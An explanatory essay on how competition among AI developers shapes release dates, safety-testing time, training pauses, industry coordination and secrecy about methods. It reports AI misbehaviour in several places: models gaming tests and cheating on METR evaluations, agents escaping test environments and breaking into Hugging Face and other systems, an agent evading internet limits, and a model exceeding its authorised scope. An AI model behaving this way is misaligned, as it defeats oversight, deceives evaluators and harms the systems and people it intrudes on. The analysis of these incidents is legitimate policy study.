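A new AI ability first appears in a laboratory's system, then the developer releases that system, and later many people use it. Competition most directly affects the release date, as it may have done with GPT-5.2, which already existed when Altman declared his code red.

### Finished but unreleased

Google first showed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. It showed a second version a year later but let few outsiders try either. CNBC reported that in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told staff that Google risked more than a start-up if its chatbot got things wrong. Google nevertheless announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, within two months, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023.

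The public waited 22 months for access to LaMDA after Google first showed it, or 10 months after Google showed the second version. ChatGPT probably shortened that wait a good deal, because Google had seemed in no hurry to release LaMDA. But LaMDA was at least 18 months old when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have affected when Google built it.

OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had been working on the model and its release plan since early August 2022. It released GPT-4 about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. When ChatGPT set off the rush of investment at the end of November, OpenAI had already had a version of GPT-4 for almost four months, so the rush could have changed when GPT-4 was released, but hardly when OpenAI first had the capability. OpenAI did improve the model before releasing it. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself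 and acquire resources, but it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, partly because it worried that the release would intensify a race, lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. It asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce this danger. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, as would a quieter launch, but OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months.

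The wait before release seems to have become shorter since then. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. An AI compiled most of this list and miclchen spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong. OpenAI may have had GPT-5 for longer. When METR assessed a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similar models internally for 60 days before release.

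When the wait between developing a model and releasing it shrinks, progress looks faster than it is. OpenAI released GPT-5 just under 29 months after GPT-4. But it had a version of GPT-4 by early August 2022 and a version of GPT-5 by 10 July 2025, a gap of up to 35 months. Dating the two models by release therefore overstates the pace of progress between them by up to about a fifth. This effect can't continue indefinitely, because the wait can't fall below zero.

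Widespread use comes much later than release. An opinion article in The National cites a survey in which 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function in 2025, but the share using AI agents was in single digits for almost every function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. Companies first have to connect AI to their own data, reorganise work and train people, and rivalry among AI developers does little to speed that up. Ordinary users may also not notice a better model. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* describes a December 2025 report that OpenAI was finding its model improvements made little difference to the average ChatGPT user. An earlier release may therefore not bring widespread use forward by the same amount of time.

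### When release helps research

An early release can still speed up later research, most obviously by bringing in money. Suppose a new model adds $1 billion a month to a company's revenue, so releasing it a month early brings in an extra $1 billion. Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on computing power for research in the first half of 2026, and the extra money would raise a budget of that size by 8% for a year. By the head-start formula, a permanent 8% rise would gain three weeks. A one-year rise would gain less, and some of the money would come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. A company can also raise money without a public release, by selling to a few chosen customers or showing the model to investors in private.

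Users also provide data. In February 2023 Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and have to test it with people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. To teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse, OpenAI used examples taken mostly from what customers had typed, with their consent. That improved GPT-4's behaviour more than its abilities. Companies can collect some data from their own staff, but a few thousand engineers won't ask everything that hundreds of millions of people ask. User data may matter less for reasoning models, which developers can train on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

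A release also shows rivals that an approach works, and some of them then try to copy it. A demonstration can do this without giving anyone access, as Google's demonstrations of LaMDA did. But people seem to react more strongly to something they can try. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that a quiet announcement may do little to prevent acceleration when a new ability is easy to use.

Companies can use AI tools to help with their next round of research without releasing them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work there. When results were easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement.

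A company could get this help without releasing the model. It would also have more chips for research, because it wouldn't need them to serve customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because a company's decisions about its own use of AI help determine what it can release later, and when. But a public release extends the help to researchers elsewhere. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, although METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

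Outsiders can see little of this internal use, so they often can't tell when a capability first existed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two cases in which independent evaluators have worked inside a leading developer. One METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its agents, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after an incident there. Most other outside evaluators have tested models remotely, shortly before release.

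### Less time for testing

Companies test models before release to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. They think countries may face a similar choice if they believe that others aren't taking comparable precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

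The most detailed account of hurried testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the safety team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. Three people said that some of the team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

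OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed, and if it had found something alarming, OpenAI would have released an earlier version that the team had already tested. Other testers had been trying to provoke harmful behaviour from versions of GPT-4o since early March, according to miclchen. They continued until late June, six weeks after the launch.

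It is unclear how much competition had to do with this. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the timing looks deliberate, but nobody quoted in the Post's account blamed a rival. Managers at a company with no competitors might also insist on a launch date.

In April 2025 the Financial Times linked the hurry to competition more directly. It reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the short tests "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests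 in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. Former staff criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

The reports' comparison of these few days with the six months for GPT-4 is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI also used those six months for safety research and improving the model. METR also had two to three weeks to examine o3, the subject of the Financial Times report. The following periods for outside testers come from miclchen's list.

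| Model | Release | Testing time and tester |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days to 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | At most 7 days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AI Security Institute) |
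| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation) |

These periods are all short, but they don't get steadily shorter, as they might if competition kept reducing them. OpenAI gave METR more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most such tests. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and often find only the obvious problems. Anthropic called the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

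Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that METR couldn't measure its time horizon reliably. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. An extra week of testing might not have resolved this. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't establish whether future models have merely learned to hide bad behaviour, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

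Companies have also sometimes published safety documents late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but published its model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no such document for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Late documents give outsiders less chance to object before a release, but writing them on time would rarely delay a model by more than a few weeks.

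### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety policies explicitly take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

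In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic similarly said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own model would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate.

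Both clauses depend on marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what other models and technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies define the risk they will accept in this way. It's a reasonable way to judge a single release, since withholding a model does little good if everyone can use an equally dangerous one. But the accepted level of risk can rise over many releases. Suppose four companies each accept any model that adds at most one percentage point to the existing risk. If each releases one such model in turn, the total risk can rise by four points without any company exceeding its limit.

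These clauses can bring a release forward only if the safeguards would have delayed it. The delay could be long if a company doesn't yet know how to make a model safe enough, and then a rival's careless release might let the company release its model many months earlier.

### Releases that waited

Competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies still released the models, but with more restrictions.

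In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its new model, Astra, and said it was strengthening its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The previous month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed an incident of its own, and a US senator had written to both companies to demand more information about their security. So OpenAI faced political as well as competitive pressure. The delay was short, since OpenAI began giving selected customers access to Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing it, according to AFP.

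The episode also suggests that rushing can delay a release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues attribute recent escapes to weaknesses in how developers monitor and contain their own agents, which independent evaluators had not yet examined in depth. If a few more weeks of checking had prevented the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI might have been able to release Astra sooner.

### How much time shorter testing saves

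Cutting a test from 20 working days to one week brings a release forward by about three weeks. Cutting safety work from six months to one, roughly the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5, brings a release forward by about five months. Most of that larger saving has already been made, because a company that now tests for only a few weeks can't save another five months by testing less.

The time saved by shorter testing adds up only if the company waits for tests to finish before it starts on its next model. Suppose it spends 22 weeks developing each model and four weeks testing it, and competition leads it to test for only one week. If it develops the next model while it tests the last one, each release comes three weeks earlier but no model exists any sooner, so the company gets a head start in deployment alone. If it has to finish testing first, each cycle takes 23 weeks instead of 26. The company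 then progresses 13% faster, which is a growth-rate change, and after five years it's more than a generation ahead of where it would have been.

Development and testing mostly seem to overlap. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 three weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, so it must have been developing that model while METR was testing the earlier one. Testing and development compete for some staff and chips, so shorter tests may free a little capacity for research. But shorter tests probably mostly bring the release forward.

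This could change if companies had to test models before using them internally. Tests now mostly take place just before a public release, when a model may already have been helping researchers for weeks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want independent evaluators to examine developers' internal use of AI continuously and report serious problems to the company's board. That wouldn't normally hold up research, though they acknowledge that such assessments could slow or displace other work. But if a serious finding led a company to stop using its best model internally, or to stop training the next one, testing would delay the capability itself. Competitive pressure to skip such tests would then speed up the development of advanced AI as well as its release.

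## Whether competitors can afford to hold back

Competition can discourage restraint because a developer that slows down while its rivals continue can lose customers, researchers and influence over how the industry behaves. Slowing down alone also achieves little, because the rivals keep advancing the frontier. In Gan's model, if one of three racing labs almost stops its research, AI that surpasses human scientists arrives only about two months later.

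Both reasons apply mainly to a company that acts alone. Most leading AI executives now say they would like the whole industry to slow down, but their companies might still speed ahead if rivals slowed down.

### When slowing down pays

Suppose two firms share a market worth $100 billion. If both go slowly or both race, each gets half. If only one races, it gets $70 billion and its rival gets $30 billion. Racing brings a chance of a disaster that destroys the whole market. That chance is the same whether one firm races or both do, because the danger comes from the most advanced system. The table gives one firm's expected earnings in billions of dollars.

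| What the two firms do | 10% chance of disaster | 40% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| The firm races, its rival slows down | 63 | 42 |
| The firm slows down, its rival races | 27 | 18 |
| Both race | 45 | 30 |

If the chance of disaster is 10%, each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms race and earn $45 billion each, though they would have earned $50 billion each by slowing down together. If the chance is 40%, each firm does best to copy its rival. This is an assurance problem, in which each would slow down if it were sure the other would too. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem when the chance of disaster passes 29%, or 17% if a lone racer got only $60 billion.

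In an assurance problem, reliable news that a rival has slowed down may be enough to persuade a company to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company will slow down only if a penalty or a binding rule makes it. We can't tell from public statements which game AI companies are in, because in both games every company would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing.

A company may also slow down alone if racing would hurt it whatever its rival does. Suppose that, in the 10% case, racing would cost the company another $20 billion in lawsuits, lost customers or government action. That is more than the $13 billion it would gain by racing against a slow rival or the $18 billion against a fast one, so it slows down either way.

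### An experiment with paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers act as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

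Players also earned a little in each round. They got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of this, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

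These rules imply the following expected points in a nine-round race if each player makes the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Players could choose again every round, and a single Unsafe round was enough to win against someone who always played Safe. At a maximum risk of 60%, that one round carried a risk of under 7% and raised the player's expected points from 59 to about 103. At 90%, it raised them to about 99. So the two higher risks look like an assurance problem, where Safe is the best reply to Safe, only if players must make one choice for the whole game.

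This may explain why the main prediction failed. The researchers expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe equally often. People's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. A 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The results in the paper's title come from analyses that the researchers didn't plan in advance. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

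The evidence about falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first move. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

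The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were South African. The players had no investors or regulators, and they had little to lose. Each player's Unsafe choices endangered only that player, whereas a disaster caused by an AI company could hurt everyone. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The results make it plausible that cautious people copy a reckless competitor, but AI companies have much more time to think than the players did, and they can talk to each other.

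### How Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company opened Claude to customers in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then, keeping Claude private would have done little to stop people from racing. Waiting may also have lost Anthropic customers, since ChatGPT was attracting users so quickly.

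Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is a clear admission that competition discourages restraint. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that the policy requires for a pause.

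Anthropic's progress has also sped up. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei called for the industry to slow down midway through METR's work, which ran from mid-August to late October. Much of the acceleration probably came before that call, so it doesn't show that he ignored his own advice. But Anthropic warned investors in a prospectus filed in October that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

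### The pauses of 2026

Companies nevertheless held back several times in 2026.

| Act of restraint | What came before it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra could be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run |
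| August: Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks |
| September: OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around limits on internet access during training | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| September: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Version 6.2 came out by late November |
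| November: Anthropic delayed training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

The details of OpenAI's pauses come from its *Path to Astra* (2026), Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Associated Press gave a different reason for the September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

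These pauses are good evidence against the strongest form of the premise, that competition always keeps companies from stopping. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models twice in two months while its rivals carried on. But it had a reason to stop that was unrelated to its rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The pauses show that a company will stop when its own systems misbehave. It's harder to say whether it would stop because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

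They also seem to have ended quickly. By late November, Mowshowitz was writing about the release of Astra 6.2, and a user had already complained that one of its agents had taken over a group of others. So OpenAI was again letting a top model use tools within about two months of the September pause. It also had a better model in-house.

Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting case because it didn't follow an incident. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, so that it more reliably does what its developers intend. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are so close together, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If the typical gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

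The true cost may be lower, because Anthropic can use the waiting chips for other research or to serve some of the customers it has been turning away. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, though they can't have thought it a disaster.

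Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. That's fair, though the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, probably the same one, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The delay looks small beside METR's estimate. Even if Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast over the year as it had the year before.

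Anthropic seems to have lost more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet the company's revenue rose 14-fold in a year. A fast-growing company can apparently withstand a delay of a few months, at least if it leads its competitors by that much.

Holding back can also help a company attract and keep staff. Business Standard reported that two Anthropic employees resigned around the beginning of September, warning about the industry's carelessness. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the company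 in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead lead others to race too. If he's right, competition may reward visible safety measures but not a slower pace.

### What companies will do only together

Amodei made a similar distinction in his September essay. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents could do. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would slow a company down least.

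Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined rivals in supporting a slowdown, but they did not share a plan for one, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

In early October, Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Releasing a cheap small model is consistent with Amodei's essay, because it doesn't advance the frontier. The powerful new models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released by late November are harder to reconcile with the essay.

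On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and unenforceable, and it doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Audits could help if the companies face an assurance problem, where each would hold back if it knew the others would too, because they could show each company what the others are doing. But in a prisoner's dilemma each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so an audit that finds they all meet their own safety standards won't slow any of them down.

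An agreement on speed might also be illegal. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name for xAI, over an alleged deal to slow AI development. They claim the deal violates antitrust law and will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. The executives' public statements include no common pace or date, so the consumers may struggle to prove that a deal exists. But the suit could discourage companies from making one, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A company that finds it too costly to slow down alone may therefore also decide that arranging a slowdown with its rivals is too risky.

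Smaller companies also suspect the leaders' motives. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market during an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power and money.

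Whether they're right depends on the kind of slowdown. If everyone had to stop, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If the rule only capped how capable a model could be, the institute could catch up with the leaders in about six months, and a company ahead of the rest would lose most of its technical lead. The leaders would still have more customers and chips. The critics' argument also implies that the leading companies would lose little by holding back together, and might even profit from it. That fits both games, in which firms do better if both slow down than if both race.

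### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure a common limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Log-perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76.

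Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position but published them anyway. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its own model. OpenAI did not promise to stop at any particular score if others kept going.

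A common limit could favour some companies over others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers their score per token. Suppose a page takes 1,000 tokens in OpenAI's system and 1,300 in Anthropic's. If both companies' models predicted the page equally well, OpenAI's would score 0.76 and Anthropic's 0.58, so a simple lower limit of 0.70 would stop only Anthropic. Developers could avoid this by measuring uncertainty per byte of text. Anthropic had not published its scores by early December. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may have prevented it until 14 December, because it had just sold shares to the public.

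In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit but see ways around it. A company could train a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would give it an infinitely bad score. That trick would be obvious, but others might not be. The proposal also leaves open who would judge disputes.

Their more serious worry is that companies would keep finding better training methods without using them. This would make the limit easier to accept, because a company could keep up its research, but also more tempting to break. The first company to break it could use all its stored discoveries at once and get far ahead. In the two-firm example, the lone racer would get more than $70 billion, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

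Anthropic's latest commitments give a rough idea of how much competition limits its restraint. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. So it says it would wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. Competition may not explain the whole difference, since Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, and companies sometimes ask legislators for more than they expect to get.

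## What competition does to the sharing of knowledge

A company can protect its lead by keeping its methods secret. If every developer does this, each has to rediscover what the others already know, and competition could slow the whole field. But competition also leads companies to release models, hire each other's researchers and copy each other's work, all of which spread knowledge.

Secrecy could outweigh the extra effort that rivalry brings, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose three equally good companies each make ten useful discoveries a year and learn half of what the other two find. Each gains 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 discoveries a year. Then suppose rivalry leads each company to make 12 discoveries but hide more of them, so that the others learn only a quarter. Each gains 12 + 0.25 × 24 = 18, and the frontier moves 10% more slowly. Rivalry would speed it up only if companies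 still learned more than a third of what the others found. Secrecy slows progress less if the companies keep making the same discoveries anyway.

### From open papers to trade secrets

In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer in enough detail for others to build one. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google.

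When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data, hardware and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

Google became more secretive too. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told researchers that the company would publish discoveries only after turning them into products. He said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers get approval from more people. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Google DeepMind said its teams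 could still publish.

The change across the industry is harder to measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The fall fits the idea that competition increases secrecy, but the earlier rise doesn't, since competition was already fierce in 2024. The index also changed its questions in 2025, which makes that year's score harder to compare with earlier ones, and it covers usage policies as well as research methods.

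The clearest recent case is Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on the company's faster progress, mentioned earlier. The report was originally about 100 pages long. Before METR published it in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to ETV Bharat. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The decision suggests that Anthropic knows something valuable that its rivals haven't worked out, and if McCandlish is right, secrecy is slowing those rivals down.

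Anthropic also limits the knowledge it shares through its models. It has made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, according to company documentation quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Competitors could otherwise use Claude to speed up their own research.

Competition can also encourage openness. Researchers like to publish, so a company that forbids it may lose them to one that doesn't. A company that is behind also has less to hide, and it can attract customers and staff by giving its work away. Most leading Chinese developers publish the trained parameters of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

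### What o1 gave away

A release can help rivals even if the company hides its method. One example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in September 2024. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also published charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. It didn't explain how it had trained the model, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

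Researchers had long suspected that letting a model think for longer would help. According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 showed that the approach worked at scale, so competitors could pursue it knowing it was possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares the effect of such knowledge to that of the first four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched. It gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

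DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1, and explained much more about how it worked. In the main experiment, DeepSeek took its existing V3 model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem several times. A correct answer earned a reward, and the training compared each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

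If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with success scored 1 and failure 0, each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce that of the failed ones. DeepSeek didn't need people to write out solutions, or a second model to judge the reasoning. The experimental model's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

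To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand worked examples so that its reasoning would be easier to read. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected examples. The paper also described two approaches that hadn't worked, which may have saved other researchers time. DeepSeek published R1's parameters but not its training data or code.

Others started building on R1 almost immediately. Hugging Face began a project to recreate the missing data and code. Researchers at Berkeley used the same basic method to teach a small model an arithmetic game for about $30. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

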